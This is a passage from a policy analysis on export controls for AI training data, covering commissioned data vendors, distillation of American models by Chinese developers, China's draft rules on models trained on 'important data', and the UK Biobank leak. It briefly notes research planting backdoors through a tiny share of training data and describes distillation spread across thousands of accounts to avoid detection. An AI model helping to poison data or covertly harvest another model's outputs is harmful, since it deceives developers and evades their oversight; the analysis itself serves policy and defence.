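- The rule would list the kinds of data it covers, from experts' written reasoning to environments, and agencies would keep the list up to date.
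- Vendors could not sell to any Chinese developer on a second list.
- For every other customer, the vendor would have a know-your-customer duty. Before a sale, it would have to find out who really owns the customer and what the data will be used to train. It would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs.
- Whistleblowers could claim the existing rewards for reporting violations of IEEPA, which come from a pool of $300 million.
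- Datasets and environments open to the general public would be exempt.

The rule would apply to data made as a service to a customer's specification. This limit and the exemption for open data are meant to avoid conflict with the First Amendment and the Berman Amendment.

Dagher expects the rule to be enforceable because vendors serve only a handful of well-known customers, whereas an AI company serves millions. Each of the largest vendors also employs tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom might report a violation for the reward. Some data would still reach China, but Dagher argues that a rule that raises Beijing's costs is better than none, just as chip smuggling is no reason to start exporting the best chips.

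### Is the rule clear, and could vendors follow it?

Commissioned data does well on secrecy, one of the five questions from the opening section. Most vendors keep their environments private and sell them under exclusive contracts, so few people hold a copy. Buyers pay a premium for exclusivity, which gives both sides a reason to keep the data private. Still, some vendors offer standard datasets to several buyers, and each buyer could pass on a copy. Environments are also easy to copy, because vendors often deliver them as containers, which are software packages that run on almost any computer.

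Describing the data precisely is harder. An order for 2,000 graded tasks to train a named model is clearly a purchase of training data. But a training environment is also software, and the company HUD makes tools that can turn any existing program into an environment. A Chinese developer could buy an ordinary accounting program and convert it in China. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are already acquiring failed start-ups just to make coding tasks from their private code. The sale of a bankrupt company's code would look like any other code sale, and hiring a consultant to write criteria for judging a loan application would look like ordinary consulting. The rule could cover such deals based on their purpose, but a prosecutor would then have to prove what the seller knew about that purpose.

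A vendor learns a lot about a regular customer, because developers test their models, find out what the models still cannot do and then order more data. A front company that wanted the same service would have to keep relaying the real buyer's test results, which might expose it.

Vendors do not always know how customers use their products, though. When Barber and Denain asked one founder whether customers used environments for practice or to generate examples, the founder said that would be "pretty hard to answer". Finding out what the data will train is harder still, and a vendor might have little evidence beyond the customer's written assurance. If a front company made a single purchase of a ready-made dataset, the ownership check would be the main safeguard.

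Sales of commissioned training data leave contracts and payment records, as sales of personal data do. A contractor might also notice that a task was written for a Chinese model. Investigators would depend on such evidence, because they could learn little from the finished model unless the vendor had planted markers in the data.

### Could China do without the American vendors?

The case for a ban depends most on whether the data is hard to replace. Dagher quotes Epoch AI as concluding that the "number one bottleneck" is maintaining quality while producing more, but the quote comes from one vendor's founder. Others whom Barber and Denain interviewed agreed that quality control was difficult. The founder also said that finding experts "isn't that hard". Dagher's best example of the labour involved is a set of test environments for which Mercor had 256 professionals work five to ten days each.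 That is five to ten years of work for one person, which is expensive, but a large Chinese company could afford it.

Some specialised training data is free. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, the public site where programmers share code. The company Prime Intellect runs a public collection of environments and offers bounties for new ones. Dagher's exemption would leave all of this available. It might also create a loophole, because a Chinese developer could pay for an environment on condition that the maker published it, giving up exclusivity but still getting the data.

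Vendors outside the United States could take over some of the business. American companies already hire overseas programmers to copy websites, and those programmers could work for someone else. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, writes that Appen, an Australian company and one of the oldest in the industry, increasingly serves Chinese developers. A ban would need Australia's cooperation to stop that.

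China is also building its own industry. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) describes two platforms, Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert, that pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (roughly $14 to $70) per task to show how they do their jobs. These figures are workers' pay, so they can't be compared directly with the American prices, which include the vendor's costs and profit. On 3 June 2026, China's National Data Administration called on experts to take a larger part in such work.

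Five days later, the government issued a plan for industrial datasets. CSET's *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a translation of the April draft, sets out six programmes, including one on data labelling. By the end of 2028, China wants datasets that have proved useful in key fields, along with specialist companies, trained staff and common standards. The target for each is only "a number of", so the government could easily claim to have met it. The draft also emphasises robots and other systems that act in the physical world, so it may do less to replace the simulated office work that American vendors sell.

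The Chinese data industry seems weak for now. Dagher cites Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" like the American one. But according to a summary of Lambert's account by bayesiansapien (2026), the developers were building data and environments themselves because the quality of outside suppliers was poor. This suggests that they can supply themselves, though inefficiently. A ban would probably slow Chinese developers down until they improved their own supply, and they could keep training models in the environments they had already bought.

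The ban might also shorten that delay. Kourabi and Patel report that Chinese investors are trying to set up local vendors that would undercut the American ones. If the estimate of $500 million is about right, a ban would give those start-ups a large market without their strongest competitors. It would also hurt some American vendors more than others, since Mercor could give up 2% of its revenue fairly easily, while AfterQuery would lose at least $50 million a year.

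### Vendors and Congress respond

The vendors came under pressure shortly before Dagher's article. On 30 August 2026, the New York Post reported that Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing were working for Chinese customers. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said such companies must stop this work if they wanted US government contracts, according to Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media. The four vendors did not answer the Post's questions, the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026). Surge had held small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July.

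Making vendors choose in this way would need no new list of data types, but it would work only on companies that want government business. In 2025, Hovde had suggested the milder step of having the Commerce Department monitor data vendors, including foreign investment in American ones. This monitoring would at least give the government its own figures.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report which found that American firms are "helping supply the data that trains PRC models". The committees recommended that Congress examine these sales, according to *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a statement from Scale AI (Fenkell, 2026).

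In a statement dated 5 December, Fenkell says Scale has long refused to sell data to Chinese developers, losing revenue as a result, and calls on other vendors to do the same. Scale has a commercial interest in this, because it sells to the American military and a ban on such sales would hurt its rivals more. It also has less business with AI developers to protect. After Meta took over much of the company in 2025, several other developers mostly stopped buying from Scale so that Meta could not see what data they wanted. Their reaction shows that American developers have their own reasons to care whom a vendor works for. They could write limits on a vendor's other customers into their contracts without waiting for a law.

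China may also restrict the trade. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) about keeping their most important training data in the country.

### Distillation

A developer that cannot buy expert data can get a substitute from a rival's model. It sends the model many prompts, keeps the answers that pass some check, and trains its own model to reproduce them, a method called distillation. This works because a strong model's answers are worked examples, much like those a vendor would pay experts to write. The rival has already spent heavily on data and training to make those answers good. Its model can also grade other models' attempts, which replaces another part of what vendors sell. Vendors themselves use models to write answers and grade attempts, and Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on models than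 on its employees.

In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed account of distillation by competitors. It had found DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that OpenAI and Google had also reported detecting distillation.

Harvesting answers can be very cheap. Suppose each of the 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, at a price of $15 per million tokens. The total would be

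16 million × 1,000 × $15 ÷ 1 million = $240,000,

which would buy at most 1,200 graded tasks from a vendor. The answers are not a complete replacement, since they include the model's mistakes and do not come with a tested environment. They are most useful for catching up, because a model trained to imitate another has little to learn from it about tasks that neither can do.

In April 2026, the Trump administration announced plans to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign companies responsible, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such campaigns. The bill was part of a package of export-control bills (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's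 Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, 2026).

In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. Their advisory lists the models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's commerce ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

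If the agencies are right, a ban on vendors' sales would hurt Chinese developers less than Dagher expects. It could also lead to more distillation, because it would give them another reason to harvest American models' outputs. Dagher cites a CNAS finding that they already do this partly because their own data industry is immature.

### A few dozen vendors or 24,000 accounts

A vendor negotiates each large contract and can ask for company documents before starting work, while an AI company routinely opens accounts for strangers. Anthropic's figures work out to an average of about 670 exchanges per harvesting account. A busy programmer could also reach that number, so no single account need look suspicious. Just Security points out that users can lie about their location and hide their identity. A know-your-customer duty covering every user would burden millions of ordinary people, and the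 harvesters could still hire someone to open accounts.

Export-control law offers little help because it applies to the content of each answer, and a single answer about spreadsheets or Python is harmless and needs no licence. Distillation shows up in the pattern across thousands of accounts. The companies being copied are in the best position to see that pattern, but each sees only part of it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes systems that spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms.

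AI companies would do better to pool what they know, but competition law makes them cautious. The national security think tank FDD (2026) explains that official guidance from 2014 allows companies to share information about cyberattacks in most cases. The guidance makes an exception for information that reveals business details or could affect prices, and records of how customers use a model might do both. Congress could remove that obstacle with a fairly narrow law.

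The companies can also close accounts and change their terms. OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on using outputs to train other models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026). But closing an account does not recover the answers its user has already collected. If anyone can download a model, developers can run it without an account and generate as much training data as their own chips allow.

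## Can a control follow the data into the finished model?

Closing an account or banning a vendor's sales doesn't affect data a developer already holds. If the developer trains a model on that data at home and sends only the model abroad, a rule on exporting datasets doesn't apply, because the dataset never crosses a border. China has proposed to close this gap by restricting the model as well.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's technology export catalogue. As CSET explains in its translation, the catalogue contains a list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of technologies whose export is restricted. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) wants to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

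Two of the proposed entries depend on a model's training data. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, quotes their wording from the annex. The ban would cover large models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and the restricted list would cover those trained on its "important data". Both are legal classes of data whose leak could harm national security or the public interest, and core data is the stricter class.

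The draft also restricts models based only on their scale or capability. According to Rong, a model needs a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The training run calculated earlier, for a model with 400 billion weights, would use about a third of the operations needed to reach the first threshold. But the entries on core and important data apply to models of any size, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. These entries therefore matter most for small specialised models, which the other thresholds would not catch.

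### How data becomes "important" or "core"

The two classes come from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Under later regulations, data counts as important if leaking, destroying, altering or misusing it may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Core data concerns national security, the "lifelines" of the economy, people's basic livelihoods or major public interests. These definitions are hard to apply to a particular file, so regulators draw up catalogues for each industry and region.

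Under Shanghai's rules on sending data abroad, *数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*, the city's internet and data offices and the regulators of each industry organise companies to classify their own data. These authorities then use the results to compile a catalogue of important data, which they file with a national coordinating office. The equivalent Jiangsu rules require companies to identify and declare their important data and to cooperate with later checks.

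Cars are a good example, because driver-assistance systems learn from video that cars record on public roads. On 3 February 2026, eight Chinese agencies published guidelines on exporting car data, with a detailed index of what counts as important (Trivium China's *Regulators release automotive data export guidelines* (2026)). A slightly older list for Beijing's free-trade zone, the city government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025), shows what such entries look like. Important car data there includes:

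- street imagery, coordinates and traffic counts from which someone could work out the location of military zones, defence firms or government offices
- the travel routes of cars used by the army and other sensitive bodies
- traffic and freight flows that reflect the state of the economy
- the locations, use and payments of charging stations, once an operator has a certain share of a region
- video from outside the car that shows faces, number plates or road signs

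The list is much more concrete than the law, but applying it still takes judgement. A photograph of a road may be important only because of what stands behind the trees. Harmless data can also become important when combined, since a thousand journeys might together reveal the entrance to a base. Almost any video filmed from a car in a Chinese city will show a face or a number plate.

Exporting important data already requires a government security assessment. Beijing's first list covered five fields: AI training data, cars, medicine, retail and civil aviation (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *千山叠璋，百川赴海*). The draft would extend control from the files to whatever a developer makes from them.

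### Registering an export

The ban and the licences are still proposals. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the announcement sets no date for the final version. But a temporary duty to register has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers every technology in the draft, including those the ministries propose to ban. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete.

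An exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can also order registration in other cases. The rules probably cover takeovers because of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. China's planning agency blocked the purchase in April 2026. Rong thinks the case did much to bring about the new rules.

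The exporter has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the technology's destination, purpose and approximate value. The announcement's summary of the form does not mention training data. In answers published the same day, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) explains that exporters must judge for themselves whether the draft covers their technology, and so whether they have to register.

DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and gone on to release models openly and license them abroad, according to Yuyuan Tantian. The account presents this as its own reporting. As *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out, people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations did not open a new market. Both companies finished within a week, which shows that the procedure can be quick. But their registrations don't test the data rule, because nobody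 has reported that either company declared core or important data. DeepSeek could have registered because of its models' capability, which Rong places in the world's top ten.

### Open release and online access

Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft is much milder. Its rules for a model that needs a licence would depend on how the model reaches foreign users.

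| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model) | Outside the control |
| Running a light version on the user's own device | Outside the control |
| Installing it on the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installing it on a customer's servers abroad | Licence |
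| Releasing it openly for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the control |

The exemption for online access makes sense if the aim is to keep the weights in China. Foreign users get answers, and the company can still cut them off. But they can also distil the model, and it may reveal any training data it has memorised. The ministry's answers mention online access only for restricted models, so it is unclear whether a foreigner could use a banned model through a website.

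Open release is harder to reconcile with protecting data. Once anyone can download the weights, a foreign army can run the model, study it and retrain it, which is more than most licensed customers could do. Yet the ministry promises automatic licences for releasing AI technology openly, because it wants to support open-source development. Its answers include no exception for models trained on important data. Unless the final text adds an exception, a developer might find it easier to release such a model openly than to install it for one foreign hospital.

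The exemptions also weaken the control in the car industry. The draft exempts light deployment on a device and products made with a listed technology. A carmaker that trained a driving model on important data could probably sell cars in Europe with the model inside, but it would need a licence to give the same model to a European parts supplier.

### What a limit of 0.1% would allow

The draft reportedly contains another exception, under which a model would not need a licence if the important data had first been desensitised (its sensitive details removed or masked) and made up no more than 0.1% of the training data. The announcement's main text, the ministry's answers and Yuyuan Tantian's explanation do not mention this exception, so it remains unconfirmed. It is still worth examining, because any such rule needs a way to deal with traces of important data.

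For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be

0.1% × 15 trillion = 15 billion tokens,

or about 60 gigabytes of text. The laboratory measurements imagined earlier came to 100 million tokens, so 150 datasets of that size would fit under the limit. A percentage also treats small and large models very differently.

| Total training data | Important data allowed at 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 1 million tokens |
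| 100 billion tokens | 100 million tokens |
| 15 trillion tokens | 15 billion tokens |

A developer over the limit could get under it by adding harmless text. To use all 100 million tokens of the laboratory's measurements, it would need a corpus of 100 billion, which anyone can take from the web. Training a model with seven billion weights on that much text would take

6 × 7 billion × 100 billion = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations,

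or about two days on 64 H100 chips. Even that would be unnecessary if the developer started from an open model that someone else had trained on trillions of tokens, and the rule counted those tokens too. The rule would also have to settle whether data that the model sees ten times counts once or ten times, and how to compare video with text.

Data that makes up a small share of a corpus can still have a substantial effect on the model. Maiwald and colleagues clearly weakened a model's predictions for viral proteins by removing 0.11% of its training entries, and Souly and colleagues planted backdoors using a far smaller share. Both experiments concern unusual cases, and most text at 0.1% of a corpus probably makes no measurable difference. But sensitive data is the most likely exception, since it tends to contain things that the rest of the corpus does not.

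American export law generally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for some destinations. This works better than a percentage rule based on training tokens, because prices at least roughly reflect how much a component matters. In a token count, a token of missile telemetry counts the same as a token of football news.

In some cases, requiring desensitisation would help more than the percentage limit. Blurring faces and number plates protects the people in a video, and the model can still learn to drive from it. But blurring does not hide a military base if the coordinates remain, and a table of regional traffic flows has no names or faces to remove. The percentage limit makes most sense as relief for a developer whose web corpus has picked up some stray car videos, though a fixed maximum number of tokens would be harder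 to evade.

### Who could check the share?

To calculate the percentage, an official needs to know how much important data, and how much data in total, went into the model. Both figures would come from the developer. Most developers keep a list of their sources and the proportions they mix them in, and under China's corpus rules, assessors are already supposed to look for records of where data came from. A separate national standard, *生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers how developers collect, process and use data in pre-training and fine-tuning. An honest developer could probably work out the percentage in an afternoon if its suppliers had told it which data was important.

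Checking a dishonest developer would be much harder. Suppose important data may make up at most 0.1% of the documents in a corpus, and an inspector draws 4,000 documents, the number in China's corpus rules. The sample should contain about four important documents if the corpus is exactly at the limit, and about eight if the true share is 0.2%. Because these counts vary by chance, an inspector who objected only to nine or more would miss the doubled share about 59% of the time, and would still wrongly accuse about 2% of developers who were exactly at the limit. A sample of 40,000 would separate the two cases easily, but only if readers could recognise important data. With street photographs, they would need to know where each one was taken.

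All this assumes that the developer shows the inspector the real corpus. The inspector cannot tell from the finished model what share of its training data came from one source, and the methods for proving what data a developer used are weakest for small additions.

The best independent evidence probably comes from the data's supplier. An official could ask a carmaker or hospital that has declared important data to its regulator which AI developers received it. The supplier's contracts and transfer logs would show how much it handed over, and the official could compare that amount with the developer's figures. This requires the commerce ministry, which would license the model, to work with the industry and internet regulators that hold the catalogues. The check would not catch a developer that trained on its own undeclared data or bought a stolen copy.

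### Should the model carry the restriction?

A model is easier to license than the files used to train it. Those files may number in the thousands and come from dozens of suppliers, but the model has a name, an owner and usually a customer abroad who signs a contract. Lawyers and banks are normally involved when a foreign company wants to install a model on its own servers or buy the firm that made it. An official who could not track the files can ask where they came from when the developer applies for a licence.

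The control would also apply at a useful point, when a developer wants to license a model to a foreign firm. A hospital may lawfully give a Chinese developer records that it could not send abroad, and the developer may lawfully train on them. Until now, export officials have mainly checked whether the records themselves left the country. Under the draft, the use of those records in training would also matter. This could be more valuable than any inspection, because companies that expected to sell abroad would have a reason to keep important data out of those models from the start, perhaps by training one version for China and another for export.

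The objection is that a model's training data is a poor guide to what the model can reveal. A driving model may have been trained on ten thousand videos from roads near a base and learned only how to follow a bend. The American limits on bulk personal data come closer to the risk, because they depend on whether the seller knows, or should know, that a chatbot can reveal the records it was trained on. Applying that test requires evidence about the model's behaviour, which an official can gather by using the model. The test would miss a model that has learned a valuable skill from secret data without memorising any of it, such as one that recognises a class of submarine. China's rule would cover that model if someone disclosed what it was trained on.

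The control relies heavily on what developers admit, because they decide whether to register and describe their own data. A company's careful records can be used as evidence against it, while a company that never questioned its suppliers closely can truthfully say that it knows of no important data. Requiring developers to document every source would reduce that advantage, but an official would still have to notice what was missing.

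Honest companies may not know how to comply. Lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng took part in discussions of the draft, and Yuyuan Tantian reports that the main concern now is whether clearer operating instructions will follow. Under rules from 2024, companies exporting data need not seek a security assessment for important data unless a regulator has told them, or announced publicly, that the data is important. It is unclear whether a developer could rely on the same protection when exporting a model.

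The catalogues also change. A company can stop exporting a dataset on the day a regulator lists it, but it cannot take the data out of a model it finished the year before. A carmaker that trained a model in 2025 on video added to the index in February 2026 might need a licence for that model, even though it was unrestricted when it was made. Retraining without the video could cost a large developer millions of dollars, and a small one might be unable to afford it. A cautious developer would refuse industrial data whose status is uncertain, which would work against the government's plan to have more industrial data used in AI by the end of 2028.

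## What would make a control on training data enforceable?

An enforceable control has to start with a description of the restricted data that people can apply without guessing. Otherwise, developers who can't tell whether their data is restricted will either turn down harmless data or break the rule by accident. Someone then has to know where the restricted data is, decide who may use it, notice when a copy leaks and prove who took it.

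### Numbers in the control list

In the SIPRI analysis, Brockmann suggests adding entries for particular sensitive AI technologies, such as face-recognition systems, to the Wassenaar or EU lists. Each entry could include technical parameters that make training data easier to classify. Brockmann gives no examples, but an entry might cover unpublished collections of more than 100,000 labelled faces photographed from at least 50 metres away. An exporter could check those numbers in an afternoon, whereas lawyers can take months to apply the present test of whether the data is "required" for a listed item.

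This approach suits data that people can count, such as faces, radar recordings or laboratory measurements. An entry is easier to write than to keep up to date. Developers may learn to do with 20,000 photographs what once took 100,000, and any change to the Wassenaar lists needs the agreement of all 42 states, including Russia. Sellers can also split a collection to stay below the limit, unless the rule adds up a year's deliveries, as the American limits on bulk personal data do. An entry that is too detailed also leaves gaps, as the 2020 American control on software for analysing satellite images did.

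Brockmann also wants governments to publish how they interpret "required" and "specially designed". The Justice Department's rule on bulk personal data is a good model because it describes hypothetical deals and explains how the rule applies to each. Similar examples could settle whether labelled photographs of tanks need a licence. They would take a few officials some time to write, and would also show evaders what doesn't need a licence.

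Parameters and guidance do little to control data with many uses. For such data, Brockmann suggests that states specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and extend their military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers and destinations. Exporters would then have to investigate their customers, which is harder than counting the photographs in a dataset.

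### A register of datasets

A register would list each sensitive dataset, where it is stored, who has a copy, and the person responsible for it. An investigator who found a suspicious file would then know whom to call. American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins already have to register, name a responsible official and keep an inventory, but these rules don't cover measurements of the pathogens and toxins.

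*The Data Station* (2020), a design for a shared research platform, extends the idea to the results people produce from the data. Its catalogue records which datasets went into each result, so an owner can set rules for results that use their data. If the owner withdraws a dataset, the platform can also remove the results that depend on it. These controls work only while the data and results stay on the platform.

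Registers suit data with few holders, because the paperwork is modest. But a full register would also show thieves what to steal and who holds it, so a public version should probably include only enough for scientists to learn that a dataset exists and request access.

### The UK Biobank thefts

In a secure research environment, the data stays on the custodian's servers. Users log in, run their code there and take away only the results. An airlock, a check on every outgoing file, is supposed to keep the data itself out of the results. The arrangement suits a dataset that many approved scientists need to use but don't need their own copy of.

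UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers, has published a detailed account of how such a system failed. From 2012, it let approved researchers download data that did not include names or addresses, under contracts that required them to delete the data when their projects ended. Whole genomes were too large to download, so in 2021 it opened an online platform to all researchers, with help from a £20 million grant. In mid-2024, it moved nearly all new access to the platform.

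The platform blocked downloads of the original files, but it had to let researchers export their results, and nothing checked whether an exported file was actually a table of volunteers' records.

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, apparently in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff checked more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or summaries that were already public, but three appeared to offer volunteers' records. In two of these cases, the hospitals said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. One of these users was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the data before exporting it, and that nobody bought any. Alibaba removed the listings with the support of the British and Chinese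 governments.

The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* says the data included genome sequences. But UK Biobank describes the data as tables of health data and says whole genomes were never downloadable. So the platform seems to have protected the genome files, which it was originally built for.

The Next Web also mentions an earlier investigation that found UK Biobank data had leaked dozens of times through GitHub. UK Biobank explains that researchers posted their analysis code there, as journals often require, and accidentally included the data. This is a strong argument for secure environments, which keep the data off researchers' computers so that they can't publish it by accident.

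Old downloads are a much bigger problem than the platform. Around 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before the change, and about 700 of them have not confirmed that they deleted it.

UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and promised to check outgoing files before reopening it. Checking them by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. UK Biobank expects an automated system in the second quarter of 2027. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported on 13 November that the platform would reopen in stages, with fuller checks on researchers and their institutions, more active monitoring and tougher sanctions. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about what they will be able to export from the platform.

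For AI, the hardest case is when the result is a trained model. UK Biobank warns that a model trained on volunteers' records might reproduce them when prompted. A reviewer can look for individual records in a table, but not in a list of weights. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 records of 100 bytes each, or 5 megabytes in all. A model with seven billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 14 gigabytes, 2,800 times as much. The records could easily be hidden in it. The safest rule is to keep the model in the environment too and have outsiders send it questions.

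### Checking who the users are

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends something similar for risky biological models. This four-level framework from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), mentioned earlier, sets looser conditions for using a tool online than for downloading it.

| Level | Example | Who may download the whole tool | Who may use it online |
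|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model that predicts whether proteins will bind to each other | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | A general model of proteins or genomes, not tested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | A model that redesigns a harmless gene-therapy virus to evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 | A model of dangerous pathogens, validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

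Users show that they are identifiable and legitimate by giving an email address or phone number and an affiliation that someone can check. If they must also have a reason for access, the developer confirms their identity by video call or an official document and looks for publications or other signs that they work in science. If they must have a specific project, the developer checks the grant or the institution's oversight and may contact a colleague who knows about the work. For risky orders, companies that make synthetic DNA often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature.

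The framework covers tools, but the same checks could also control access to datasets. Carter and Butchello point out that if a model's training data is unpublished, controlling access to the data also helps to control access to the model. GISAID, an international database of influenza and other virus genomes, already requires an institutional email address and acceptance of its terms. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS set up tiered access to data from a study of how AI-designed sequences could get past DNA order screening. Simple checks are cheap, but the higher levels need trained staff, and smaller organisations told Carter and Butchello that legal fees were a burden.

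None of these checks would have stopped someone from borrowing a colleague's account at UK Biobank. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use that case to argue that oversight must continue after approval and that institutions must answer for what happens to the data later. UK Biobank has banned the hospitals involved, which is hard on their other scientists but gives everyone in a laboratory a reason not to share passwords.

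### Logs and forensic audits

A good access log lists who opened which records, what code they ran and which files they took out. In the forensic audits that Brockmann recommends, a specialist might copy a computer's drive, recover deleted files and compare them with the server's log. These audits suit data on a known organisation's machines, but they are expensive, so a regulator would have to choose its targets carefully.

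The company that runs UK Biobank's platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. The backup logs go back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete. An independent expert concluded that without the anonymous email, UK Biobank might never have learned of the sales. Custodians of sensitive data should keep logs for as long as the data is dangerous, and store them where the platform's administrators can't change them.

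Audits are also better at finding copies than at ruling them out. One of the Chinese hospitals said it had inspected every storage device the culprit used and found no more data, but UK Biobank could not check this independently. A log also would not record someone photographing the screen. At 50 records per screen, copying 50,000 records would take 1,000 photographs, which is tedious but possible. Letting users run calculations without displaying the records would make this kind of copying much harder.

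### Countries with equivalent data

If several countries have made the same measurements, a thief or a buyer can go to the least careful one. Suppose each country has a 10% chance of losing a copy in any year. If five countries hold equivalent data, the chance that at least one of them loses it is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

An agreement among countries would need common definitions, similar checks on users and a promise to help with each other's investigations. The countries could also accept each other's secure environments, so that a scientist approved in one could work in another without moving the data. This kind of agreement suits fields with few data producers, such as research on dangerous viruses.

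Such controls have partial precedents. The Australia Group, an informal forum of governments, coordinates export controls on pathogens and related technology, but China and Russia are not members. In Britain, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) sets out how government-funded holders of this data should decide who gets access, including applicants from abroad.

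The main drawback is political. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees doubted that scientists in other countries would use a platform run by the American government. A platform run by several governments might attract more users, but the governments would have to agree on whom to exclude.

### Five mechanisms proposed in 2024

Measures like these can apply at several points between the people who produce data and the developers who train on it. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) reviewed 15 such measures and focused on five that had received little attention. Governments have since adopted parts of most of them.

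| Mechanism | Who would carry it out | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries, to detect unauthorised use | Data producers | Left to the owners |
| Filtering out harmful content | Mainly developers | China requires it for unlawful content; some American developers filter out hazardous biology voluntarily |
| Reporting on datasets | Developers and vendors | The EU and California require public descriptions from developers |
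| Better security for datasets and the programs that generate them | Anyone who holds them | American rules cover some deals in bulk personal data and some genetic databases |
| Know-your-customer duties | Vendors | In force in the United States for bulk personal data, but only proposed for commissioned training data |

Most of the adopted rules protect privacy or copyright, or control what chatbots say. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) treats the EU's summaries and China's requirement for lawful data sources as the first legal steps towards governing what developers train on. Both are useful, but neither limits what a model can learn to do. A developer could comply with both and still train on a dangerous dataset it had bought legally.

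Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data threatens their scheme. It is a particular problem for know-your-customer duties, because a developer that generates its own examples has no vendor to check it.

### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Suppose a university plans to measure how well 50,000 variants of a virus protein escape antibodies, and its government has adopted all the measures above. The control list covers unpublished measurements of this kind for more than 1,000 variants of a listed virus, so the lead scientist knows before the first experiment that the rule applies. Bloomfield and colleagues would put the data at BDL-3 or BDL-4. The university registers the dataset and names a custodian. The laboratory's instruments write directly to a secure environment, so no early copies sit on students' laptops.

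A vaccine company abroad asks to use the data. Giving staff in another country access to the records would be an intangible transfer, so the government has to license it. The licence names five people and one project, lasts a year, and requires any model trained on the data to stay in the environment. The custodian checks the five users' identities, confirms the project with someone else at the company and gives each user a hardware key. The custodian also gives each project its own record numbers, as UK Biobank does.

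In March, the log shows one account reading all 50,000 records at night and exporting a 5-megabyte file labelled as charts for a paper. The reviewer should open the file and stop the export, but is busy and lets it through.

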